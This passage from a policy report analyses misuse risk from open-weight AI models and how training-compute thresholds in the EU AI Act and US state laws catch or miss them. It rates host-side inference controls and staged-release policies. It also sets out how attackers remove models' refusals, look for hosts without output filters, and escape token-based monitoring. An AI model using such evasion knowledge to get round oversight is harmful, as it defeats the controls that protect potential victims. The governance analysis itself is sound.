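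Writing 12 candidates per turn raises the total to about 100,000 tokens, or 5 cents. The second model must also read the conversation with each candidate, which takes roughly another 100,000 tokens. If that model is larger and priced at $3 per million tokens, this adds 30 cents. By these rough estimates, checking the candidates can cost more than writing them.

An operator could hold about seventy plain conversations with the compute needed for one that uses this kind of selection. Since selection raised the small model's effect only by about half, the number of conversations has far more influence on the total effect than the compute used for each. The main exception is when few people are willing to talk, because the operator may then run out of people to talk to.

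The real limit on persuasion may be people's willingness to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and doubt that people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI in everyday life. The effects also faded, with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remaining a month later. AISI studied people who used chatbots to research political issues, without any attempt to persuade them, and found that the chatbots affected their knowledge about as much as an ordinary internet search did.

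#### What the verifier costs

Persuasion has no clear sign of success like the flag in a capture-the-flag hacking exercise. People may hide their opinions or change them later, and their answers vary for reasons unrelated to the conversation. If opinion ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two persuasion methods takes about 1,600 people per group.

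The verifier in the experiment avoided this problem by learning from 56,283 earlier conversations. At nine minutes each, these took about 8,400 hours of participants' time, or about $84,000 at $10 an hour. That is far more than the tokens for a single conversation cost, but the developer pays it only once. If someone published such a verifier, other users would pay only to run it.

### Fraud and phishing

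Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to reveal information, open a harmful file or send money. A fraudster can tell whether a message worked more reliably than a persuader can, because a payment is clear evidence of success. But the fraudster gets that evidence only after the target has seen the message, so the relevant measure for each target is close to pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

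As in persuasion, the cheapest way to use more inference is to approach more people. An approach that uses 20,000 tokens costs about one cent at GLM-5.2's average price. If one person in a thousand paid, the tokens would cost about $9 per victim, and if one in ten thousand paid, they would cost about $92. Both response rates are invented to illustrate that token costs can be low even when nearly every attempt fails. They are not estimates of how often such fraud succeeds.

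The real total would be higher, because a fraudster also needs contact details, accounts that providers haven't blocked and a way to receive money without being traced. Attempts on different people also aren't fully independent, because once an email provider recognises a campaign, its filter can stop thousands of messages at once.

Extra inference for each target could be used for research, a more convincing message or a longer exchange. The persuasion experiments give some reason to expect exchanges to work better than single messages. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. These percentages can't be used as a fraud success rate, because a person asked for money has a reason to be suspicious, while a participant loses nothing by changing a political opinion.

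Wallace and colleagues cite reports that attackers have used language models to write phishing messages. These reports show that the misuse happens, but not how many recipients responded, how much each attempt cost or whether an open-weight model would have worked as well. Even a measured click rate would overstate losses, since many people who click a link never enter a password or send money.

### Ranking the domains

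Hacking is the domain whose inference needs researchers understand best, followed by persuasion, biology and fraud.

| Domain | How the user can check an output | Evidence on extra inference |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Often automatic and nearly free | Success measured at many token budgets, though mostly in simulations |
| Persuasion | Surveys of many people, or a model trained on them | A measured gain from choosing among 12 or more replies, but no full curve |
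| Biology | Slow and expensive laboratory work | No gain from voting on one test; mixed evidence on whether heavier use helps novices |
| Fraud | A reply or payment, after the target has seen the message | Token costs can be estimated, but the trials above didn't measure payments |

The evidence is stronger for persuasion than for biology because Hackenburg and colleagues tested extra inference directly, on thousands of people and with open-weight models. But they only compared a single reply with the best of a dozen, which doesn't show how much a hundred replies would add. The large biology trials measured the effect of having access to AI rather than extra inference, and mostly used closed models from 2025.

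The log-linear curves from cyber tests can't fill these gaps because they come from agents that could keep trying until they passed an automatic check. A biologist waiting for an experimental result, or a persuader guessing at someone's private opinion, has no such check. To measure a curve in either domain, researchers would have to randomly assign people different token budgets and record their laboratory results or changes in their opinions. For fraud, they would need to do the same with consenting participants and count simulated payments as well as clicks.

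## Which models training-compute thresholds catch and which they miss

The laws that give developers of powerful AI models extra duties apply above a threshold of training compute, so none of the inference in the runs described so far counts towards it. The leading open-weight models of 2026 are close to the European Union's threshold and well below the American ones.

### The thresholds in force

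The EU's AI Act sets the lowest threshold, at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. A model above it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which places it in the "systemic risk" category, where the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply. The threshold was unchanged as of 27 July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities don't create such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria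 include benchmark results, autonomy and number of users.

Since August 2025, developers in this category have had to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

The Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, but only if the model is below the threshold for systemic risk. The licence must also be free and open, so publishing the weights is not enough. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI, so the model would probably not qualify for the exemption at any level of training compute.

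In the United States, individual states set the training-compute thresholds, which are ten times the EU's. *Beyond FLOPs* (Finn, 2026) places state regulators between the EU's comprehensive approach and the federal government's removal of barriers to AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

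President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Next Web reports that the White House's newer voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but so far does not cover open ones.

| Rule | Line | Status | Counts fine-tuning | Counts synthetic data | Counts inference after release |
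|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Yes | Yes | No |
| California | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Not specified | No |
| New York | 10^26 | Due to apply from January 2027 | Yes | Not specified | No |
| US executive order | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | No |

The EU's count is the broadest. An explanatory passage in the Act includes any computation meant to improve a model before deployment. Its examples are pre-training (the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Some of that computation is inference. If a developer has a model write a million solutions to programming problems and trains a new model on the best ones, the computation used to write them counts towards the new model's total. Computation that users later run on the finished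 model doesn't count, even for the same task.

### Where open-weight models fall

Few developers publish their training compute, but many publish the parameter and token counts needed to estimate it. DeepSeek reports 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens for V4-Pro, which comes to about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard approximation (6 × active parameters × training tokens). The same calculation gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters.

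The table combines these calculations with Epoch AI's estimates and adds two older models from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

| Open-weight model | Training compute (FLOP) | Uncertainty | EU line (10^25) | US state lines (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | "High-precision" | Above | Below |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | "High-precision" | Above | Below |
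| Kimi K3 | No published figure | Number of training tokens unknown | Probably above | Almost certainly below |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | At least 9.4 × 10^24 | Leaves out post-training | Too close to call | Below |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | "Likely" | Probably below | Below |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | "Confident" | Probably below | Below |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 4.8 × 10^24 | "Likely" | Probably below | Below |
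| GLM-4.7 | 4.4 × 10^24 | "Likely" | Probably below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 | "Likely" | Probably below | Below |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | At least 2.5 × 10^24 | Leaves out post-training | Probably below | Below |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | No published figure | – | Unknown | Unknown |

The labels in quotation marks come from Epoch AI's database, where "confident" means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate, and "likely" means within a factor of 10. The range for gpt-oss-120b therefore runs from about 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the range for Kimi K2.5 from 5.8 × 10^23 to 5.8 × 10^25. These ranges and those of the other three models with these labels all cross the EU line, but none reaches 10^26 FLOP.

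Whether V4-Pro exceeds the EU threshold may depend on what counts as training. Its pre-training compute is about 6% below the threshold, so training on 35 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion would have put it over. DeepSeek also trained separate expert models in different subjects and merged their abilities into the final model. If that work took more than 6% as much compute as pre-training, V4-Pro is above the threshold by the EU's count.

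Better disclosure might not show whether a model near a 10^25 FLOP threshold is above or below it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about pre-training, credits a developer for reporting compute to one significant figure. At that precision, 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP becomes 9 × 10^24, while 9.6 × 10^24 becomes 10^25.

No figure is available for the amount of data used to train Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports 104 billion active parameters, so the model's pre-training passes 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reported 15.5 trillion tokens for a much smaller model released a year earlier. If K3 was trained on as much data as V4-Pro, its total would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It would need 160 trillion tokens to reach the American thresholds.

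When a developer publishes neither number, outsiders can try to infer training compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out being above.

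GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are the most important gap in the table. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, and GLM-5.3 later took that place. Epoch AI's comparison lists no training compute even for their predecessor, GLM-5. If GLM-5.3 used more than 2.3 times as much training compute as GLM-4.7, it is above the EU threshold.

### How the line ages

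The two models in the table most clearly above the EU threshold, Llama 3.1-405B and Nemotron-4 340B, both date from 2024. DeepSeek V4 Flash has perhaps a fifteenth of Llama's training compute, yet in 2026 it succeeded in 86% of its Cybench attempts and beat the closed model Opus 4.8 at the same spending cap.

A fixed training-compute threshold misses increasingly capable models each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train would take between about 5 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP three years later.

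Newer models can score higher on Epoch AI's capability index with less training compute. The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored 126. Less than two and a half years later, gpt-oss-120b scored 141 with under a quarter of the compute. That 15-point gap is almost twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4, a closed model released six months earlier, with about one eighty-sixth of its estimated training compute, though the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative.

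Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when algorithmic improvements or better hardware make this necessary. The number of large models is also growing, and raising the threshold would keep the regulated group small. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But catching efficient models such as V4 Flash would require lowering the threshold.

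Whether the threshold should move up or down over time depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes models with systemic risk as the most advanced at a given time, or those with an equivalent impact, and says that the set may change as the technology advances and society adapts. On that view, an old capability can stop being a systemic risk once people have adjusted to it. But a hospital with outdated software may never adjust, and a model that could break into its systems remains just as dangerous after better models are released.

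### Can inference lift a model over the line?

Ord's first argument is that inference can make a model below a threshold as capable as one above it. His rule of thumb adds the two kinds of compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. That much training compute would exceed every threshold in the table of laws, but the model's actual training compute would exceed none of them.

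The value of 0.7 comes from earlier research suggesting that ten times the inference is often worth between 0.5 and 1 orders of magnitude of training. Ord warns against relying too heavily on such a formula. With four orders of magnitude more inference, the same model could be equivalent to one trained with 10^26 FLOP at the low end of that range or 10^28 at the high end. Part of the evidence comes from board games, in which the program always receives the result.

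A 10,000-fold increase in inference compute is modest in absolute terms because the baseline is small. Ord takes about 1,000 tokens as a typical answer from a model of GPT-4's generation, so the increase brings it to 10 million tokens. That costs less than $5 at GLM-5.2's average price, and AISI's range runs allow ten times as many tokens.

AISI's cyber results allow a rough test of the rule. They compare the gain from a larger token budget with the gain from newer models, and the exchange rate between the two is:

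exchange rate = log₁₀(equivalent increase in training compute) / log₁₀(increase in inference)

For the best closed models, using twenty times the tokens gave the same gain as six to eight months of progress. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite growth in training compute of 4 to 5 times a year. With the efficiency gains included, effective training compute grows about 8 to 30 times a year. Six to eight months of progress then equals 3 to 10 times the training compute, which puts the exchange rate between about 0.35 and 0.75. Ord's 0.7 is near the top of that range.

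The exchange rate between inference and training compute is much lower for a weak model. GPT-4o would have needed roughly a hundred million times its original token budget to match Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, even if its performance had kept improving with more tokens. The two models were eighteen months apart, which corresponds to about 23 to 160 times more effective training compute. Eight orders of magnitude more inference compute would therefore have replaced only about 1.4 to 2.2 orders of magnitude of training compute, an exchange rate of 0.17 to 0.28.

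These are crude estimates, since some of the progress between models came from training them to use long runs better. But the exchange rate has a very large effect on whether inference can carry a model over a line. The increase in inference that a model needs is:

(threshold / training compute)^(1 / exchange rate)

| DeepSeek V4 Flash | To match a model at 10^25 FLOP | To match a model at 10^26 FLOP |
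|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate of 0.7 | 7 times the inference | 190 times |
| Exchange rate of 0.25 | 260 times | 2.6 million times |

Anyone could cross either threshold with a slightly longer run at the higher rate, but at the lower rate the American thresholds are out of reach for nearly everyone.

Theory suggests that the rate varies. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues model reasoning as a search through a network of skills learned in training, and find that the best way to use inference compute depends on the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model. Their framework also supports Ord on one point, because it allows reasoning to bring out abilities in a model whose performance has stopped improving with size.

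The argument's main limit, as Ord acknowledges, is that performance can plateau as inference compute increases. He wrote that a model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the inference might be unable to use most of it, but that laboratories were quickly finding ways to push plateaus back. Results from closed models have since supported him. AISI found no plateau on narrow tasks at 50 million tokens. Open-weight models had only partly caught up by mid-2026. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of The Last Ones, and once a model stalls, extra inference compute can replace almost no training compute.

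Extra inference compute also helps models above the threshold. If every model gains about the same amount, the threshold still separates stronger models from weaker ones, although models just below it can do more harm than the people who set it expected. The first argument is therefore a serious objection to a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger, but a weaker objection to one meant to identify the most advanced models.

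For current open-weight models, more efficient training seems to be a bigger problem for training-compute thresholds than inference compute. V4 Flash beat Opus 4.8 on Cybench without a larger budget, although it took many steps per attempt, so inference contributed somewhat. But Llama 3.1-405B could not become a comparable hacking agent just by running for longer, even though it was trained with fifteen times as much compute as V4 Flash.

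### Does the cost of inference make open weights safer?

Ord's second, more reassuring argument is that open-weight models become less dangerous if every user has to pay for heavy inference. He makes the same point about stolen weights, since a thief who wanted to serve a model as widely as a leading company does would spend far more on inference than the developer spent on training.

Most attackers don't need to operate on that scale, and the measured runs cost between about $1 and a few hundred dollars. Even GLM-5.3's working exploits for Firefox cost about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

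The Firefox result also exposes a gap in the argument. Ord assumes that users pay for inference again with every task, as they would for a new essay or legal question. But an exploit can be reused on every computer with the same flaw until the owner installs the fix. One person can therefore pay for the inference once and many people can use the result, as with training.

The argument would be somewhat stronger if a dangerous capability appeared only in much longer runs. A run 10,000 times as long as AISI's would process a trillion tokens and cost about $460,000 at GLM-5.2's average price. Most criminals couldn't afford that, at least until prices fell. No one has published a test at that budget, so there is no published evidence that an open-weight model would show a capability there that it lacks at 100 million tokens.

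Price matters more for misuse that has to be repeated for each victim. A separate long run against each of 10,000 organisations would cost $460,000 with GLM-5.2 but only about $12,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The obstacle described in the second argument is real but small here, and it limits the size of a campaign more than it prevents a single attack.

### Ord's two-part threshold

Ord considers whether a revised threshold could include the inference compute people use after release. He sees a serious problem, because current thresholds identify dangerous models, while a threshold that included inference would depend on how each person uses the model. The same weights could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another.

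He suggests a possible alternative that looks only at the model. It would cover:

- systems with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training
- systems above a lower line, such as 10^24 FLOP, whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference

Every open-weight model in the table with known or estimated training compute is above 10^24 FLOP. Those from 2025 and 2026 are mostly reasoning models or agents, so the second part would cover them. It would leave out Llama 3.1-405B and Nemotron-4 340B, which came out before developers commonly trained models to reason at length. The EU threshold does nearly the reverse, and is a worse match for what the models can do in hacking tests.

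Almost every new model now gets some training in long reasoning, so the proposal's second condition would exclude very few. The rule would then become a plain threshold of 10^24. Ord acknowledges that his proposal would be more complex and have fewer bright lines. With open weights, someone else can also supply the missing post-training after release, so a model could meet the condition without its developer doing anything.

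### Thresholds as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the original defence of thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not determine by itself which precautions a developer takes. They recommend using it as a first filter to identify models that regulators should examine more closely. What happens to each model would then depend on evaluations and risk assessments.

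Compute suits this role because developers can measure it early. According to a passage in the AI Act cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons, training takes considerable planning, so developers should know before training ends that they will exceed the threshold. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. CAISI and AISI published their findings on GLM-5.2 after its weights had been released and could no longer be recalled.

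Training compute also has a single value for each model, though outsiders may find it hard to learn, while a capability score depends on how the model is tested. AISI's estimate of how long a task the best models could handle rose from 2 hours to 14 hours when AISI raised the token budget. A law that set a threshold of 10 hours would have to specify the token budget, the scaffold and the set of tasks, and developers would have reason to dispute all three.

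*Beyond Training* finds broad agreement in the literature that thresholds are useful for this first stage but not enough on their own. It also reports a stronger criticism from the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. The comparison of V4 Flash with Llama 3.1-405B supports her argument.

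Missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model has to do some unnecessary testing and can contest the presumption, whereas a dangerous model that is missed may get no further review. A first filter should therefore be set low enough to make misses rare, and for hacking with open-weight models, 10^25 FLOP no longer looks low enough. In principle, the Commission can make up for this by designating models the threshold misses, but it has to identify each model and reach a decision, probably after the release.

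### Three ways to miss a risk

A threshold can fail because **the model's training compute is below it**. V4 Flash and gpt-oss are probably below the EU threshold, and every open-weight model with known or estimated training compute is below the thresholds in the American laws. *Beyond Training* lists four ways, identified by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, that a developer could have a very capable model below a threshold. Three involve building on existing models, by fine-tuning them, reusing their components or expanding a smaller model. The fourth is to rely on heavy inference. The EU counts compute broadly enough to cover some of the first three, but only if regulators know how the developer built the model.

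Even when a model is above a compute threshold, **its developer may be beyond the law's reach**. Kimi K3 is the clearest example. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, legally has the same duties as a European developer. But a company with few assets or customers in Europe has less to fear from a fine. The Commission can order a model off the European market, but that would not stop someone in another country from downloading it and attacking a European target. In California, the heaviest duties depend on revenue, so a new company could train a model above 10^26 operations and face only the lighter ones.

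Lowering the threshold would not fix this second failure. An EU threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover every Chinese model in the table that has a compute estimate, but their developers would be just as hard to compel to comply.

In the remaining case, the law covers the model and the developer obeys it, but **the duties have no effect after download**. Protecting a model against theft is pointless when its developer gives it away. Reporting incidents is difficult for a company that can't see how people use its model. A fix in the next version doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

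People who modify a downloaded model rarely take on duties of their own, because the Commission's guidelines generally count them as its new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For V4-Pro, that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Princeton-led team that raised an open-weight agent's success rate by more than 40% had a budget of eight GPU-hours, or at most about 3 × 10^19 FLOP on H100 chips. The one-third rule spares thousands of harmless adaptations from heavy paperwork, but it would also exempt nearly any change that makes a model better at hacking.

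Only duties that apply before an open-weight model's release can still prevent harm, because the developer can then decide not to publish it. OpenAI did its worst-case study of gpt-oss before release, but voluntarily. Training gpt-oss took about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the model was probably below the threshold at which EU law would have required a systemic-risk assessment.

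## Rules that take inference into account

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't control how much they spend on running it. A rule that takes inference into account therefore has to apply to the developer before release, to the companies whose computers run the model, or to the people who deal with attacks.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who must act | Effect once weights are public |
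|---|---|---|---|
| Testing at stated budgets | A planned release | Developer or government institute | Can't change downloaded copies, but can warn defenders |
| Duties on hosts | A request to a hosted model | Hosting company | Covers hosted copies only |
| Duties on firms that rent out chips | A rental | Cloud company | Covers rented servers but not privately owned ones |
| Delayed or staged release | Test results or a fixed period | Developer | Ends on publication |
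| Preparing defenders | A closed model gaining a dangerous capability | Governments, software makers and users | Continues to work |
| Clearer police powers | A suspected crime | Legislators and police | Works where someone holds records |

### Testing before release

AISI wants evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, which only some organisations do. For an open-weight model, a useful report would also give:

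- the success rate at several token budgets, and how the evaluator counted reread text
- the number of attempts at each task, and whether the agent learned when it had succeeded
- the scaffold, and whether the evaluator tested a version that doesn't refuse requests
- the total cost, including failed attempts

Developers could still choose a budget that makes a model look safe. Zhang proposes that they describe the assumed attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. They could then base the test budget on that attacker's finances. For example, $10,000 would pay for about 217 range runs with GLM-5.2, so developers would learn little from ten runs about what an attacker with that much money could do.

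The budget should also allow for falling prices, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. If costs fell tenfold each year, testing what $10,000 will buy in two years would cost $1 million today, which few evaluators could afford. AISI suggests that the field may need ways to estimate the results of long runs from shorter ones.

It is hard to show that results have levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues set the limit for a plateau at a gain of one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. In a test with 70 tasks and five attempts at each, a single success in the second half of the budget adds 0.29 points, equivalent to 0.95 points per tenfold increase. A second late success would put the model above the limit, so one attempt in 350 can determine whether the results count as a plateau. Cost per success provides another check, because if it is still falling at the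 largest budget, the test stopped too early.

The compute for such tests is cheap. At AISI's average of $10 per 50-million-token attempt, 350 attempts cost $3,500, and ten range runs at $85 each add $850. Raising every budget tenfold would bring the total to about $43,500 if costs rose in proportion. Staff and test environments probably cost more, since AISI spent five months building Zero Energy.

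The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators, in a speech that Zhang quotes, that a good test result can't prove a model is safe. Zhang notes that government bodies recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for doing so. A model may therefore be released despite a bad result.

### Duties on companies that run models

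Hosting companies can still act after a model's release because they see every request to the copies they run. *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, assesses 20 ways to govern inference, using evidence from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. It rates 15 as deployable, meaning at least one major company already uses the basic technology commercially. Two more could be ready in two to three years, two need five to ten years of research, and one is speculative.

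An option that can be deployed may still fail to stop an attacker, so *Beyond Training* rates each option against twelve kinds of adversary: developers, model operators, users and people who retrain the model, each at three levels of capability. The third column below counts the "adequate" ratings among the cases where the option applies. The last column shows who could use the option as a main means of control.

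| Option | Readiness | Adequate ratings | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens per request | Deployable | 3 of 6 | National regulators, platforms |
| Classifying work by the parts of the model it activates | Near-term | 0 of 8 | None |
| Counting reasoning and cached tokens separately | Deployable | 3 of 8 | None |
| Tracking which region served a request | Deployable | 2 of 6 | Treaty members |
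| Identifying customers and tracing requests | Deployable | 2 of 6 | National regulators, platforms |
| Measuring power and cost per request | Speculative | 0 of 6 | None |
| Secure hardware that proves which model ran | Near-term | 2 of 9 | Treaty members |
| Mathematical proof that a model produced an output | Needs research | 0 of 3 | None |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Needs research | 0 of 9 | None |
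| Signing an agent's tool calls | Deployable | 5 of 9 | Treaty members, platforms |
| Reporting capability tests | Deployable | 4 of 9 | Treaty members |
| Logging the documents a model retrieves | Deployable | 0 of 6 | None |
| Showing a model's reasoning | Deployable | 2 of 12 | Industry bodies |
| Licensing access | Deployable | 3 of 6 | National regulators, platforms |
| Filtering outputs | Deployable | 2 of 12 | National regulators, platforms |
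| Restricting where a model runs | Deployable | 2 of 6 | National regulators, treaty members, platforms |
| Limiting each customer's rate of use | Deployable | 2 of 6 | National regulators, platforms |
| Restricting an agent's actions | Deployable | 2 of 9 | Platforms |
| Isolating an agent's tools | Deployable | 2 of 9 | Platforms |
| Suspending a customer or model | Deployable | 2 of 9 | National regulators, platforms |

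About a quarter of the applicable ratings (38 of 154) are "adequate". The options work best against users with few resources, with 13 of the 20 rated adequate, compared with only three against the most capable users. Against a state that runs the model itself, none is rated adequate and 17 are rated inadequate.

People who retrain a model can remove its built-in refusals, but a host's separate filter can still catch harmful output from the modified model. RUSI points out that nothing requires hosts to use such filters, so an attacker can look for a host without one. A law requiring filters could close that gap, but only for hosts within the country's jurisdiction.

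The ratings don't cover open-weight models run on private machines. *Beyond Training* finds no shared means of monitoring there and treats control of the hardware as the fallback. It associates running a model privately mainly with well-resourced attackers, but anyone can rent a suitable server by the hour. The poor ratings against states are therefore probably the better guide to private use of open-weight models, even when the attacker is an ordinary criminal.

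One author assigned all the ratings. A second person checked the readiness ratings of seven options, agreed on five, and differed by one step on the other two. Nobody rechecked the ratings against adversaries.

### Why token counts can't single out misuse

Hosts already count tokens for billing, so a rule could require them to report heavy users, but a 100-million-token attack run is not unusually large. *Beyond Training* lists Anthropic's limits as 30,000 input tokens per minute for its lowest customer tier and up to 10 million for its highest. If every token counted towards the limit, a run of 100 million tokens would take about 56 hours at the lower rate and ten minutes at the higher one. A limit strict enough to prevent the run would also hinder ordinary programmers.

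Attackers are also rare among heavy users. If a host has 100,000 heavy users and ten of them are attackers, a rule that flags every heavy user would be wrong 9,999 times out of 10,000. Even if the host used a detector that also examined content, and it caught 90% of attackers and wrongly flagged 1% of other heavy users, it would flag about 1,000 innocent customers along with nine attackers.

*Beyond Training* also warns that limits on inference compute will become outdated, just as training-compute thresholds do, because newer models need less compute for the same task.

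Hosts could learn more by reading what customers write, but this raises serious privacy objections. *Beyond Training* compares checking individual requests to communications surveillance, and says it is unresolved whether laws such as the EU's data protection rules would allow enough checking to be effective. Secure hardware could in principle check some facts about a run without exposing its text, but regulators have no legal framework for requiring this.

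Bank monitoring is the closest precedent that *Beyond Training* finds. Over thirty years, more than 200 jurisdictions have built up rules requiring banks to identify customers and report suspicious payments. The comparison supports identity checks more than a token limit, because the size of a payment is a better indicator of possible harm than the number of tokens.

#### Firms that rent out chips

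Researchers have proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI. A rule based on the size of training runs would miss nearly all misuse. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP takes about 2.8 million H100-hours at full speed, while running eight H100s for 15 hours takes 120 H100-hours, less than one twenty-thousandth as much.

Checking every customer's identity, whatever the size of the rental, would avoid that problem. It could help investigators trace an attack afterwards, though it wouldn't show which rentals were dangerous. It would also burden many small, legitimate customers and miss anyone who owned suitable hardware.

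### Delayed or staged release

A developer can give defenders time by publishing weights late, or by giving selected defenders access first. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly rejects a simple choice between open and closed models. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a mathematical model to compare four policies:

- controlled access, with the developer or a gatekeeper deciding who can use the model
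- a defender-first window, followed by public release
- immediate release of the weights with default safeguards
- immediate release with minimal restrictions

Under restriction, sophisticated attackers and defenders each look for a substitute, such as a stolen or foreign model. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding one, at a rate λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ. The baseline rates are 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If the model has usefulness q to a group, immediate release increases that group's expected capability after t years by:

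q × e^(−λt)

With q set to 1 for both groups, release adds 0.39 for sophisticated attackers after one year and 0.50 for defenders. Withholding the model can therefore hold back defenders more than the sophisticated attackers it is meant to hold back. But opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get a similar model, gain nearly the full 1 from release. The best policy depends on how much harm or protection each group produces with its extra capability.

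A defender-first window gives a head start only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years:

chance of a head start = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the attackers' rate, and Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5 per year. At that baseline, four months of exclusive access gives defenders a 50% chance of a head start, and unlimited exclusive access gives only 72%. Eleven days, the delay between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights, gives 7%. Defenders had no exclusive access in that case, because Moonshot AI opened the hosted model to the public during those 11 days.

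#### Results and assumptions

With the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does best, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs:

| Best policy | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

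These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. It does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes.

Commey's model also assumes that the developer keeps its promises, that sophisticated attackers can remove safeguards, and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. It treats the times at which attackers and defenders find substitutes as independent. This fits open-weight models poorly, because when a developer publishes one such as GLM-5.3, both groups can get it on the same day. Commey acknowledges excluding such shared events.

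Inference costs affect the result because people can download a model before they can afford to run it. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for Kimi K3, while RUSI bases its cost estimate for a leading open-weight model on eight recent ones. Many small organisations couldn't afford either setup, though a hosting company can run the model for them. When Commey added a delay between publication and use, immediate release with safeguards beat the defender-first window only if defenders could start using the model sooner than sophisticated attackers.

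Six quantities that Commey's model needs remain unmeasured:

- how long sophisticated attackers take to find an adequate substitute
- how long defenders take to find one they can legally use, and what it costs them
- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection
- how many attackers can act only because of public release, and how much harm they do
- how much extra defensive work wider access produces, and how the costs of attack and defence compare
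- how often hosted models block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether sensitive evidence can stay in-house

Without these figures, the model can show what an argument for or against release depends on, but not whether a particular developer should publish.

### What defenders gain from open weights

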